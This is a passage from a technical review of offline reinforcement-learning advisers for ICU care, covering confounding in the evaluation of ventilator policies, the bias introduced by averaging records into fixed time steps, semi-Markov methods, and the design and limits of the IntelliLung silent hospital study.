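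Murray and colleagues cite randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs, which gave a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), and consider the benefit in OVISS larger than expected. However, the OVISS figure of 0.81 is an odds ratio. Converted to a risk ratio, it is about 0.90, which is closer to the trials' result and within their confidence interval. The trials also tested whether the drug helps, while OVISS examined when to start it, and some later analyses of a vasopressin trial suggest that timing matters. The trials therefore neither confirm the OVISS result nor rule it out.

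VentPilot's result is in days, so calculating an E-value requires a different conversion. With the standard deviation of 10 days assumed earlier, a common approximation gives E-values of about 2.5 for the Seoul difference and 2.0 for Mayo. These are higher than the OVISS value, but confounding by how hard patients are to treat could plausibly be that strong. In the invented example, hard patients were 2.25 times as common among those whose care differed from the advice, and they had 12 fewer ventilator-free days. An E-value also accounts only for hidden confounders, not for the possibility that recovery itself raises the agreement score.

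Researchers could repeat the analysis with a fixed protocol, such as small breaths with moderate PEEP, in place of VentPilot's advice. If patients whose care closely resembled the protocol had just as many extra ventilator-free days, the original result would be little evidence for VentPilot in particular. The comparison would have to be fair, though. Murray and colleagues criticise OVISS for comparing its rule with simple ones that start vasopressin too late by current standards. One started it only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but Murray and colleagues considered 0.25 more realistic.

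### A trial of the advice

Target-trial emulation could remove some of these problems. Researchers write down the trial they would like to run and then imitate it with existing patient records. For VentPilot, they might take every eligible patient six hours after ventilation began, compare defined ways of setting the ventilator from then on, and start counting everyone's outcomes at that same point. The review of advice on heart-support devices recommends this method for decisions about starting treatment. A patient's later recovery would no longer affect which group they were placed in, but making the groups comparable would still depend on the recorded measurements.

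A randomised trial would also deal with the hidden differences, because chance would decide whether a patient's doctors saw VentPilot's advice, making easy and hard patients equally likely to be in either group. Both groups should receive good lung-protective care, or the trial might only show that VentPilot beats outdated settings. Doctors who see the advice for one patient may apply what they learn to patients in the other group, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Randomising whole ICUs instead of patients reduces this problem but requires more patients.

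A trial could run VentPilot in both groups but show its advice in only one, so that the researchers could measure how much the advice changed treatment. They should still compare everyone assigned to the advice with everyone assigned to usual care, whether or not doctors followed the advice. Comparing only the patients whose doctors followed it would bring back confounding, since doctors may follow the advice more often in easy cases.

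Trials of this general kind are feasible. REALVENT randomises patients at several centres to test algorithm-driven feedback. Its protocol counts deaths by day 28 separately from ventilator-free days and includes a measure of workload for the clinicians who receive the feedback. *Machine Learning Ventilator Decision System VS. Standard Controlled Ventilation* (2022) registers a trial comparing a learned system with standard ventilation.

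A trial of VentPilot would need more patients than the published differences suggest. With a standard deviation of 10 days, about 165 patients per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.1 days. But if most patients already receive care similar to what VentPilot advises and the average gain is only 1.2 days, the trial would need roughly 1,000 patients per group, even if doctors always followed the advice.

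## An experiment on cutting records into fixed time steps

The AI Clinician, VentAI and DeepVent all work in four-hour steps, but ICU care doesn't follow that schedule. A doctor may change a ventilator setting twice in ten minutes and then leave it alone all night. Researchers create the steps afterwards through temporal resampling, or binning, usually by averaging everything recorded in each block of time. Frost and colleagues found resampling in 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed. In their experiment, it made learned policies worse than the simulated doctor the policies had learned from, and the usual evaluation on old records did not reveal this.

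### Why researchers use fixed blocks

The Q-learning update treats every step as equally long, so a regular table of states and treatments is convenient. Longer steps also leave fewer gaps in the table. In *Self-reported attitudes versus actual practice of oxygen therapy*, Helmerhorst, Schultz and colleagues (2014) found a median of 214 minutes between blood gas tests in three Dutch hospitals. At that rate, most one-hour steps would contain no blood gas result.

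Researchers have to fill such gaps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a ventilator policy called EZ-Vent, mostly in four-hour steps. Even so, 66% of their 21,595 eICU patients had missing data, and for those patients a median of 87% of the data was filled in. The researchers used the most recent earlier value or, if there was none, the value from the next step, which gives the learner information from the future.

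Habit also influences the choice of step size. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps, and traces the convention to the AI Clinician.

### How averaging can reverse cause and effect

In an invented example, a ventilated patient's oxygen saturation falls suddenly, a doctor raises the oxygen fraction (FiO₂), and the patient recovers.

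| Time | Event | Saturation | FiO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Routine reading | 96% | 40% |
| 08:50 | Oxygen falls | 84% | 40% |
| 09:00 | Doctor raises FiO₂ | no reading | 60% |
| 09:30 | Oxygen recovers | 94% | 60% |
| 11:00 | Routine reading | 95% | 60% |
| 14:00 | Routine reading | 96% | 60% |

Averaging over four-hour blocks, with each FiO₂ setting weighted by how long it lasted, gives this:

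| Block | Average saturation | Average FiO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 96% | 40% |
| 08:00–12:00 | 91% | 55% |
| 12:00–16:00 | 96% | 60% |

The dangerous reading of 84% has disappeared, and the middle block shows a setting of 55% that nobody used. The researchers must also decide which state belongs with which treatment. If they take both from the middle block, the learner is trained on a patient at 91% who receives 55% oxygen. But two of the three readings behind that 91% came after the doctor acted, so the state already includes some of the treatment's effect. This is look-ahead bias, because a policy used at the bedside would not have those later readings.

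*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) deals with this bias. According to Frost and colleagues, the recommended solution is to take the state from the block before the treatment. In the example, the learner's data then show a patient at 96% who receives more oxygen and drops to 91%, so the fall that prompted the treatment looks like its result. In the next step, the recovery looks like the result of the afternoon's 60% oxygen, although the patient had recovered by 09:30.

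The reversal happens whenever a reading and the response to it fall in the same block. If the response comes d minutes after the reading and blocks of w minutes start at arbitrary times, the chance of both falling in the same block is 1 − d/w. For a ten-minute delay, that is 83% with one-hour blocks and 96% with four-hour blocks.

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, had already shown that averaging can make a helpful treatment look harmful. They simulated a treatment given more often when recent readings were low, then averaged the readings over blocks of different lengths. With the two longest blocks, their model estimated that the treatment had the opposite of its true effect. The error disappeared when treatment no longer depended on the readings. They describe the problem as a form of confounding, because averaging removes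 the exact values and times that influenced treatment. Even if a database records every confounder, averaging can therefore remove some of them before a model is trained.

### Insulin records from real patients

Frost and colleagues measured how often a glucose reading and the staff's response fall in the same time block, using records from 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin infusions. They looked for readings above 10 mmol/L that staff followed with more insulin within four hours, and readings below 3.9 mmol/L that staff followed with less insulin or none. They found 39,342 high-glucose pairs of reading and response, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low-glucose pairs, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

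Over 70% of the pairs fell within a single block, and the share rose as the blocks got longer. Such short delays would produce this pattern. For a 14-minute delay, the formula gives 77% with one-hour blocks and 94% with four-hour blocks. The researchers count all these pairs as reversed because they take the state from the previous block.

That count overstates how many pairs would mislead a learner, because if a patient's glucose was already high in the previous block, the extra insulin still appears to follow a high reading. The reversal does the most harm when glucose changes suddenly. Averaging also hid many high and low readings (3 and 11 mmol/L average to a normal 7) and merged separate insulin adjustments into one.

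### The diabetes simulator

Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes to test how such records affect a learned policy. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal studies. Their version had 30 virtual patients. After each decision, the simulator held the insulin rate for a random time between ten minutes and two hours.

A program trained inside the simulator acted as the doctor. The researchers chose a version that performed at about 70–80% of the program's best, so that the learners had room to improve on it. They recorded 10 million state transitions under its treatment and prepared the data in four ways: with natural timing, with every ten minutes treated as a separate decision, in averaged two-hour blocks, and in averaged four-hour blocks.

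The researchers trained three algorithms on each version. One imitated the simulated doctor, and the other two were conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning, which learns values only from treatments that appear in the data. They trained each combination 50 times and tested the policies on six virtual patients not used in training.

| Training data | Result in the simulator | Estimate from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) |
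|---|---|---|
| Natural timing | CQL and implicit Q-learning clearly beat the simulated doctor | Reasonably accurate |
| A decision every ten minutes | Implicit Q-learning slightly better than the doctor, the others no better | Reasonably accurate |
| Two-hour blocks | No algorithm beat the doctor | Much too high |
| Four-hour blocks | All three did worse than the doctor | Much too high |

Scores with four-hour blocks were up to 60% lower than with natural timing. When a policy trained by imitation learned from averaged blocks, nearly all its simulated runs ended early because glucose became dangerously low or high. Such a policy does not choose treatments by their estimated value, so overestimating a treatment's value cannot explain the failure, and the averaged records themselves must be a large part of the problem.

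FQE predicted that policies trained on averaged blocks would earn 1.5 to 3 times the returns they actually earned. It used the same averaged records as the policies, so it repeated their errors. A researcher with only those records would have seen a large improvement over the doctor and might have proposed a trial. FQE did well with natural timing, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated doctor knew nothing that the data left out. In an ICU, hidden confounders would remain even if the timing were accurate.

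Treating every ten minutes as a separate decision avoids averaging, but the resulting policy relies on frequent chances to correct its doses. It might raise insulin sharply, as if the dose could be lowered ten minutes later, when the next decision is two hours away. These policies also did worse than expected when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors build up when two hours contain twelve decisions instead of one.

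The experiment does not fully separate the effects of damaged records from those of a mismatched schedule. The four-hour policies had to act either every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours. A hospital could instead run such a policy every four hours on averaged measurements, but the researchers did not test this. In a simple grid game where the learner must avoid lava, they dropped every second step without averaging anything, and performance still fell, so timing alone can cause some of the loss in performance.

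### Would ventilators and antibiotics show the same problem?

Oxygen saturation usually responds to a change in FiO₂ within minutes, at least as fast as glucose responds to insulin, so a four-hour average can hide a crisis on a ventilator just as easily. Averaging can also make cause and effect appear to reverse. How often this happens depends on how quickly staff respond, and there is little evidence on that.

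Helmerhorst and colleagues compared ventilator settings at one blood gas test with those at the next. When blood oxygen was below 7 kPa (about 53 mmHg), staff had raised FiO₂ by the next test in 35% of cases, left it unchanged in 47% and lowered it in 18%. This comparison cannot show how many minutes passed before a change. If staff usually respond within 15 minutes, as they did with insulin, about 94% of the responses would fall in the same four-hour block as the reading that prompted them.

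Averaging over four-hour blocks merged more decisions in the simulator than it would in ventilator records. The simulated doctor made a new decision every 65 minutes on average, so a block merged nearly four of them. In both cases that Peine and colleagues published, doctors changed ventilator settings less than once per block on average. Even then, a single change could be placed before the reading that prompted it.

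The simulator also gave the learner only four inputs: glucose, the insulin rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrates. Averaging glucose removes much of that information. An ICU record has dozens of other measurements, some of which might still show that something went wrong. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may be unusually sensitive for this reason.

Random decision times could bias the result in the other direction. Real doctors return sooner to patients who worry them, so the time between decisions partly indicates how ill a patient is. Fixed blocks discard this information, but the simulator's random intervals never contained it. The simulator may therefore understate this part of the damage from fixed blocks for ventilated patients.

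All three algorithms were also model-free, meaning that, unlike the AI Clinician, they did not first learn to predict how a patient's state would change. Methods that learn to make such predictions are not necessarily safer. The model that Schulam and Saria used predicted future measurements but still got the direction of the treatment's effect wrong.

The argument is more speculative for antibiotics, because none of these studies measured how quickly doctors act on the results that guide antibiotic treatment. Antibiotics work over days, so averaging a few hours of temperature readings probably loses little. But researchers may also choose longer steps for slower treatments. If doctors change a drug six hours after a culture result and researchers use one-day steps, the result and the change fall in the same step 75% of the time. If the state is taken from the previous day, the new drug would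 then seem to come before the result that prompted it.

### Are shorter steps enough?

Shorter steps reverse fewer pairs, but they make policies harder to evaluate. Sun and Tang trained sepsis policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays, taking each state from the step before the treatment. They then evaluated every policy on test records cut into steps of each length. When the test records had longer steps than the policy, Sun and Tang filled each longer step by repeating the policy's first recommendation.

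The table gives some of the results. Survival counted as 100 and death as 0, so a value is roughly the percentage of patients who survive. The doctors' value was 94.1. The effective sample size (ESS) is out of about 2,750 test patients.

| Policy's step | Value on one-hour records | ESS | Value on four-hour records | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
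| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, though the preference is mild. Most of the confidence intervals include the doctors' value, and the four-hour policy has the highest value on one-hour records, although that estimate rests on the least data. The pattern also changed when the researchers used a neural network to estimate the doctors' habits during training.

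Shorter steps reduced the effective sample size because they give a policy more chances to differ from the doctors. With eight-hour records, the effective sample size exceeded 300 for all four of these policies. Sun and Tang's results neither confirm nor contradict the simulator experiment, because their estimates come from resampled records and have no true result to be compared with.

### Keeping the natural intervals

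Frost and colleagues recommend leaving each decision at the time it was made. This requires a semi-Markov decision process, a decision model in which the time between decisions can vary. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, show how to adapt most offline methods that learn Q-values. The Q-learning update becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γᵏ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

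Here k is the number of time units until the next decision, and R is the sum of the rewards during that time, each discounted for its delay. Suppose γ is 0.99 per ten minutes and the best value in the next state is 80. If the next decision comes after ten minutes, that value is discounted to 79.2. If it comes after two hours, k is 12 and the value is discounted to 70.9. The ordinary update would use 79.2 in both cases.

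Fatemi and colleagues developed the method for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, because patients keep taking the same dose until their next clinic visit and the time between visits varies. In simulated tests with variable timing, only the adjusted algorithms learned the best policy. Only one of the 50 studies in the review by Frost and colleagues modelled irregular decision times, and it was a warfarin study that Fatemi co-authored.

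EZ-Vent partly does this. Liu and colleagues cut a four-hour step short when oxygen fell below a limit or blood acidity left a set range, with a minimum length of one hour. Averaging over the step is then less likely to hide a crisis. But if the new step starts at the alarming reading, a response ten minutes later still falls in the same step as that reading.

Their formula also applies the same discount at every step, whatever the step's length. With their γ of 0.99, survival at the end of 48 hours is discounted at the start to about 90% of its full value if the period has 12 steps, but to only 62% if alarms divide it into 48. Survival would therefore unintentionally count for less in unstable patients.

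Natural intervals are also difficult to use because the update needs the rewards between decisions, when there may be no measurements. Fatemi and colleagues fill these gaps with a straight line from one clinic visit to the next, which they defend as medically sound for warfarin. The same method could be badly wrong for a patient on a ventilator. If the 08:50 reading in the invented example were missing, a line from 96% at 06:00 to 94% at 09:30 would show no crisis.

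ICU records also show when a setting changed, but seldom when a doctor considered a change and decided against it, whereas the simulator marked every decision. In the Dutch hospitals, staff left FiO₂ unchanged after 47% of the low oxygen results, and it is unclear from the settings alone whether someone chose to wait or had not yet looked at the result. If researchers count only changes as decisions, the policy cannot learn when waiting is right.

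The intervals may also change once doctors start using the system. A policy trained on natural timing learns what happens when a setting stays in place until a doctor would normally return. If doctors come back every 15 minutes because of its advice, or stay away longer because the advice reassures them, the recorded intervals no longer describe how patients are treated.

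## IntelliLung: ventilator advice recorded silently in hospitals

Researchers tested VentAI, DeepVent and VentPilot only on records of past patients. IntelliLung is a ventilator adviser from a consortium funded by the European Union. In May 2025 its developers began enrolling patients in a study that runs the system on live data and hides its advice from the staff. They had trained it on records divided into one-hour steps. These steps are shorter than VentAI's, but a single step can still combine a reading with the staff's response to it.

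### Six settings at once

VentAI and DeepVent chose three settings, but Yousuf and colleagues, who developed IntelliLung's learning methods, wanted to choose six: the ventilation mode (volume-controlled or pressure-controlled), breathing rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and FiO₂. Dividing the numerical settings into ranges gives 18,144 combinations. Removing those that no doctor in the data had used left 53.6% of them. This filter is loose, because a combination passes if a doctor used it even once, for any patient. Doctors set the volume of a breath in one mode and its pressure in the other, so the researchers could also ignore whichever setting did not apply. That left 6.9% of the original combinations, or about 1,250.

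Ranges cause another problem when someone has to convert them to single numbers. Suppose a policy advises a PEEP of 8–12 cmH₂O, and doctors whose choices fell in that range set 8 in 60% of cases and 10 in the rest. The average is 8.8, which none of them used. A number drawn at random from the range could be 11.3. When several settings are converted this way, the patient may get a combination unlike any in the records, even though doctors had used values in every range. Of the four conversion methods Yousuf and colleagues compared, using the most common value in each range stayed closest to recorded practice, and drawing uniformly at random from the range strayed furthest.

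Their alternative is to learn the numbers directly. HybridIQL, the more cautious of their two methods, adapts implicit Q-learning. For each state s, its policy gives a probability for each ventilation mode and a bell curve for each numerical setting. Training makes the average of

exp(βA) [ log π_d(m | s) + log π_c(x | s) ]

as large as possible. Here m is the mode the doctor chose, x stands for the numerical settings, and π_d and π_c are the policy's probabilities for the two parts. A, the advantage, is how much better the recorded treatment's estimated return is than the usual return in that state. The method therefore imitates doctors, but gives more weight to decisions that seem to have worked. If β is 5, a decision with an advantage of 0.2 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with an advantage of −0.2 gets 0.37.

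This avoids the conversion, but a bell curve can also be centred on an unusual value. If half the doctors used a PEEP of 5 for similar patients and half used 10, and both groups of patients did equally well, the best-fitting curve is centred on 7.5.

HybridEDAC, the second method, searches more freely for good settings. It trains 25 value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, because their estimates should differ most for settings that are rare in the data.

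Yousuf and colleagues also improved conservative Q-learning (CQL) for settings divided into ranges, by using a factored critic. It replaces one value for each whole combination with a sum of values for the separate settings:

Q(s, a) ≈ q₁(s, a₁) + q₂(s, a₂) + … + q₆(s, a₆)

The network then estimates a few dozen values per state instead of thousands, and a record with a PEEP of 10 helps estimate the value of that PEEP in every combination. However, the sum leaves out interactions between settings, which can matter in ventilation. At 15 breaths a minute, reducing each breath from 8 to 6 ml/kg lowers the air moved per minute from 120 to 90 ml/kg, so carbon dioxide may build up. At 20 breaths a minute, breaths of 6 ml/kg still move 120 ml/kg. A factored critic has to assign the same value to the change from 8 to 6 ml/kg at both rates.

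### A reward for days off the ventilator

VentAI and DeepVent based their final rewards on survival, which depends on much besides ventilation. IntelliLung's main reward is ventilator-free days, calculated as

VFD = alive × max(0, min(t_re, 30) − t_mv)

where "alive" is 1 for survivors and 0 for patients who die, t_mv is the number of days on the ventilator and t_re is the day on which doctors had to put the breathing tube back. A survivor who leaves the ventilator for good after 4 days scores 26. If the tube goes back in on day 10, the score is 6, even if the patient needs it for only one more day.

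A smaller reward depends on whether seven measurements, including blood acidity, oxygen, carbon dioxide and blood pressure, are within safe ranges. Experts from several hospitals chose the measurements and their weights. Each hour on the ventilator also subtracts one point, so that a policy cannot earn more by keeping a stable patient ventilated.

With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a reward ten days away keeps only 9% of its value. Yousuf and colleagues therefore add the ventilator-free days to the reward every hour instead of only at the end. Before weighting and discounting, a survivor ventilated for 5 days collects 25 points in each of 120 hours, a total of 3,000. One ventilated for 10 days collects 20 points in each of 240 hours, or 4,800. The total keeps rising until day 15, although the researchers argue that the reward does not encourage longer ventilation because it falls to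 zero for the longest courses. The hourly penalty does discourage longer ventilation, and in their tests the learned values were generally lower for longer courses, so the combined reward does not seem to favour delay in practice.

To choose the weight for ventilator-free days, the researchers measured how well the learned values correlated with both ventilator-free days and time within the safe ranges, then looked for the best compromise. With the chosen weight, the correlation with ventilator-free days was 0.56 and the correlation with the safe ranges stayed high. A reward for survival could match the 0.56 only with a weight so large that the correlation with the safe ranges fell to 0.13. These results show that the reward balances its two aims, but they are not evidence that patients would do better, since the values were trained to predict that same reward.

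### Results on old records

The researchers used data from MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID on 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. They estimated each policy's return with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and also measured how typical its advice was of recorded practice. The figures below come from the first version of their paper, in 2025. Values closer to zero are better in the first column and mean more typical advice in the second.

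| Policy | Estimated return | Closeness to practice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −8.83 | not given |
| HybridIQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Factored CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| HybridEDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

All three policies had higher estimated returns than the doctors. The researchers used FQE for both the policies and the doctors, which is a fairer comparison than DeepVent's, which set an FQE estimate against the doctors' actual results. But the estimated gain grows with the distance from practice. Larger departures may really help more, or FQE may overestimate the value of unfamiliar settings, and it is impossible to tell which from old records. Yousuf and colleagues prefer HybridIQL for its balance of the two measures. In the published version, with revised training and evaluation, HybridIQL also had a higher estimated return than factored CQL, so the order of those two depended on technical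 choices.

The first version also shows how charts of how often a policy uses each setting, like those for DeepVent, can mislead. HybridEDAC chose small, medium and large tidal volumes about as often as doctors did, but its choices were far from those doctors made for patients in the same state.

### The version in the hospitals

The system now running in hospitals is a factored CQL model, not HybridIQL. Its developers trained it in April 2025 on 10,057 ICU stays from the three databases and kept 2,515 for testing. According to the study's protocol (*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, September 2026), the retrospective checks included a medical review of how often the model and the doctors used each range of settings. Yousuf and colleagues had described the limits of charts that compare these frequencies. The full validation results are due in a separate paper.

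The study will include 530 adults whom doctors expect to need a ventilator for more than 24 hours, at hospitals in Dresden, Sabadell, Madrid and Warsaw. It excludes patients expected to die within 48 hours. Software collects data from the ventilator, monitors and laboratory, and a separate computer in the hospital calculates and stores the advice. Doctors treat the patients as usual without seeing the advice.

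The main endpoint is the share of time the doctors' setting is within the advised range. The researchers calculate it separately for PEEP, FiO₂, breathing rate, and the volume or pressure of each breath. They have not set a level of agreement that would count as success.

No agreement results have appeared yet. Only the lead hospital was enrolling patients by the end of August 2025, according to *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database. The study is due to finish at the end of 2027, according to its protocol. Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists another IntelliLung study with the same endpoint and an expected completion date of 1 September 2026. In an earlier poster, Yousuf and Li report that the policy performed as well as clinicians or better in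 animal tests. That would be valuable evidence if the animals were ventilated on its advice, since a silent study cannot show how a body responds to the advised settings.

In the protocol's sample-size calculation, which is based on unpublished pilot data, an eighth of a standard deviation equals about 4 percentage points of agreement for FiO₂ and 3 for PEEP. The standard deviations are therefore roughly 32 and 24 points, so agreement is likely to vary greatly between patients. A single median for all patients will hide much of that variation.

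### What agreement can show

High agreement is easier to reach for some settings than for others. In the training data, PEEP averaged 6.6 cmH₂O with a standard deviation of 2.6, and tidal volume averaged 7.7 ml/kg with a standard deviation of 1.8. The first version of the technical paper used ranges 4 cmH₂O wide for PEEP and 1 ml/kg wide for tidal volume. If the deployed model uses the same ranges and the settings roughly follow a bell curve, a system that always advised a PEEP of 4–8 cmH₂O would agree with doctors about 55% of the time, and one that always advised a tidal volume of 7–8 ml/kg would agree about 22% of the time. Agreement of 60% would therefore be only slightly better than constant advice for PEEP, but far better for tidal volume. Comparing IntelliLung with constant advice would make its results easier to interpret.

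A system could also score well by repeating what the doctors had already done. The protocol lists the ventilator settings as part of the patient's state. If the model receives the current settings as input, advising no change would produce perfect agreement. Doctors often leave settings alone for hours, so even a system that repeated the settings from an hour ago would score highly. High agreement may therefore mean that IntelliLung would change treatment little if doctors could see its advice.

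A high average can also hide bad advice in the hours that matter most. Suppose a patient spends 48 hours on the ventilator, and oxygen falls dangerously during three of them. A system that agrees with the doctors for the other 45 hours but gives bad advice during those three still reaches 94% agreement. Agreement on each setting may also overstate agreement on the treatment as a whole. If each of the four settings matches 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four match only 24% of the time.

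Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. If doctors give breaths of 9 ml/kg and IntelliLung advises 6–7, the system's advice is closer to the guidelines. If it advises a lower PEEP for a patient whose lungs collapsed the last time someone lowered it, the doctors are right, and the system may lack the information to recognise this. According to the protocol, disagreement is not evidence of poor performance, and the comparison reflects care at four leading European ICUs, where practice may itself depart from guidelines.

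Some of the other endpoints are more informative. The researchers will record whether doctors later changed a setting in the advised direction and how long they took. Suppose IntelliLung advises less oxygen at ten o'clock and the doctor reduces it at one. The patient may already have been ready at ten, or may have become ready only at one. A doctor reviewing the case could often tell which, especially if the system also advised reductions that nobody later made.

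The study will also count "missed opportunities", meaning periods when doctors gave more than 8 ml/kg with a PEEP below 5. Unlike agreement alone, this measure judges the doctors against an outside standard. But the definition is narrow, because it excludes a patient who receives 11 ml/kg with a PEEP of 5. The researchers also plan to compare survival and ventilator-free days between patients with high and low agreement, which would have the same weakness as VentPilot's main result.

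### What a silent run does test

Silent evaluation mainly tests whether the system works on uncleaned data. Researchers preparing old records can correct units, remove impossible values and leave out patients with too little data, but a live system has to give advice at any hour with whatever data has arrived. The table gives invented examples of what can go wrong and how each problem would show up in a silent run.

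| Problem | Example | Sign in the stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | The blood gas machine stops sending results | Blood oxygen stays exactly the same for 12 hours |
| Wrong unit | Haemoglobin arrives in g/dl instead of mmol/l | Values are about 1.6 times too high |
| Missing values | Nobody has measured driving pressure since the evening | Advice relies on a reading from many hours ago |
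| Implausible advice | The system advises large breaths for very stiff lungs | Advice breaks a guideline limit |
| Unstable advice | The advised PEEP goes up and down every hour | Many reversals while the patient is stable |

These faults can endanger patients even if the policy is good, and a silent run reveals them without exposing anyone to the advice. The study staff will record why each data interruption occurred so that engineers can fix a feed before a doctor has to rely on it.

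Live data may also differ from the training records in subtler ways. *Waveform data capture substantial variation in tidal volume and other respiratory parameters* (2026) compares continuous ventilator measurements with the values staff documented, and warns that documentation can miss meaningful variation. A model trained on documented values may have learned from a typical breath in each hour. If its live feed picks up one unusual breath, such as a cough, the advice could change for no good reason.

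A silent run cannot test the distribution shift that a policy's own choices would cause. Suppose IntelliLung advises a PEEP of 8 for the woman with pneumonia, but her doctor raises it to 12. An hour later, the system gives advice for a patient whose PEEP is 12, so the study doesn't show how she would have fared at 8 or what the system would have advised next. Its advice can therefore look sensible at every hour of the study and still harm patients if doctors follow it all day.

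The silent study also does not show how doctors would respond to the advice. *IntelliLung* (Huhle, Koch and colleagues) describes the intended bedside version, in which the system updates the patient's state every hour and a clinician accepts or rejects each suggestion. Finding out whether clinicians would reject bad suggestions requires a different kind of test.

### Different hospitals, older records

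IntelliLung's study can partly examine the other source of distribution shift, a new hospital or period. Of the patients used to develop the system, 88% came from eICU and HiRID, whose records end in 2015 and 2016. The hospitals now testing it are in countries that supplied none of the data, and they began enrolling patients about nine years after the newer database ends. If practice has moved towards smaller breaths since then, a model that stays close to its training data may give advice that differs from what doctors do today because its records are out of date.

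Patient selection may have widened the gap. Yousuf and colleagues excluded patients who had no recorded values for at least one required variable. Only 1,538 of their patients came from MIMIC-IV, whereas VentAI's researchers had found 11,943 periods of ventilation in the same hospital's older records. Patients with values for every variable are probably sicker and more closely monitored than most. About 25% of the patients in IntelliLung's training data died in the ICU, which fits this explanation, but differences between the hospitals could also explain that rate.

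The three databases also recorded different things. The figures show the share of time points at which a value was available.

| Measurement | HiRID | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving pressure | 99.7% | 99% | 61.4% |
| Tidal volume | 99.9% | 99% | 78.9% |
| PEEP | 99.8% | 99% | 80.8% |
| Blood oxygen pressure | 96.7% | 88% | about 75% |
| Arterial oxygen saturation | 97.7% | 54% | 96.5% |

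The developers filled gaps with the patient's most recent value, as a doctor relies on the last blood test until a new one arrives. But eICU supplied more than half of the ventilation hours, so roughly a fifth of all hours had no current value for driving pressure. In pressure-controlled ventilation, driving pressure is also one of the settings the model learns to choose, so where nobody recorded it, the developers had to assume that the treatment had not changed.

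Gaps in the records can also be informative. Suppose staff at one hospital calculate driving pressure only when a patient's lungs worry them, while a computer at another hospital records it every hour. At the first hospital, a fresh value suggests a sicker patient. A model trained mostly on such records may treat frequent changes in the value as a sign of danger and give overcautious advice at the second hospital, where the value changes routinely. Checking each hospital separately, and looking at the age of each measurement as well as its value, would help to find this problem.

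Yousuf and colleagues tested one transfer between hospitals by training policies on eICU and HiRID and evaluating them on Boston patients in MIMIC-IV. HybridIQL performed best, and its advice was more typical of recorded practice than the doctors' own decisions. This is possible because a policy can give the usual treatment every time, while doctors sometimes make unusual choices. The result is reassuring about gross errors, but it doesn't show that the patients would have done better if doctors had followed the advice. The IntelliLung hospitals are also running a different model.

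In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model*, Roggeveen and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis on the Boston data, then evaluated it on AmsterdamUMCdb. The patients and the doctors' treatment habits differed markedly between the two databases, but off-policy evaluation favoured the learned policy over the doctors' decisions in both.

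The Amsterdam result is better evidence than a second test in Boston would have been, because a policy that relied on quirks of one hospital's records should have done worse in Amsterdam. Confounding could still favour the same policy in both countries. The Amsterdam estimate is also unreliable if Dutch doctors seldom gave the treatment the policy advised.

### Watching for shift after installation

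A system that suits a hospital when it is installed may stop doing so after a new guideline, a new type of ventilator or a change in which patients the hospital admits. The simplest safeguard is to keep comparing incoming data with the training data. One common measure, the population stability index, divides a variable into ranges and calculates

PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of the training data in range i, pᵢ is the share of recent data and log is the natural logarithm. In an invented example, 35% of training hours had small breaths, 43% medium and 22% large, and a hospital now has 60%, 32% and 8%. The index is 0.31. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The index is cheap to calculate every week, but it gives no indication of whether the advice has become worse. It can also miss a change in how variables fit together,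 such as a new sedative that makes the same heart rate mean something different.

A second safeguard is to estimate how confident the system should be in its recommendation for each patient. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* does this with a technique called conformal prediction. In general, the technique compares a new case with past cases set aside for the purpose, and lowers confidence when the new case looks unusual. A system could withhold its advice when confidence is low. But the technique's statistical guarantee assumes that new patients resemble those set aside, so it weakens when a hospital's patients change. Regularly replacing the comparison cases with recent local ones would help.

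Outcomes are the most relevant thing to monitor, but changes in them take the longest to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 25% to 30%, a hospital would need about 1,250 patients before the change and as many after it. An ICU that ventilates 500 patients a year would take two and a half years to treat the second group. Measurements such as blood oxygen and driving pressure respond faster, though a policy can improve them without improving survival.

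While the advice is hidden, a fall in how often doctors' settings agree with it can give early warning of a problem. If their settings matched the advised PEEP range 70% of the time last year and 50% this year, either practice or the data feed has probably changed, and someone should find out which. Once doctors can see the advice, they may follow it, and agreement can stay high while the advice gets worse. A hospital could preserve the warning by hiding the advice again for a few weeks each year, or for a small random share of patients.

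## OptAB and T4: choosing and timing antibiotics from records

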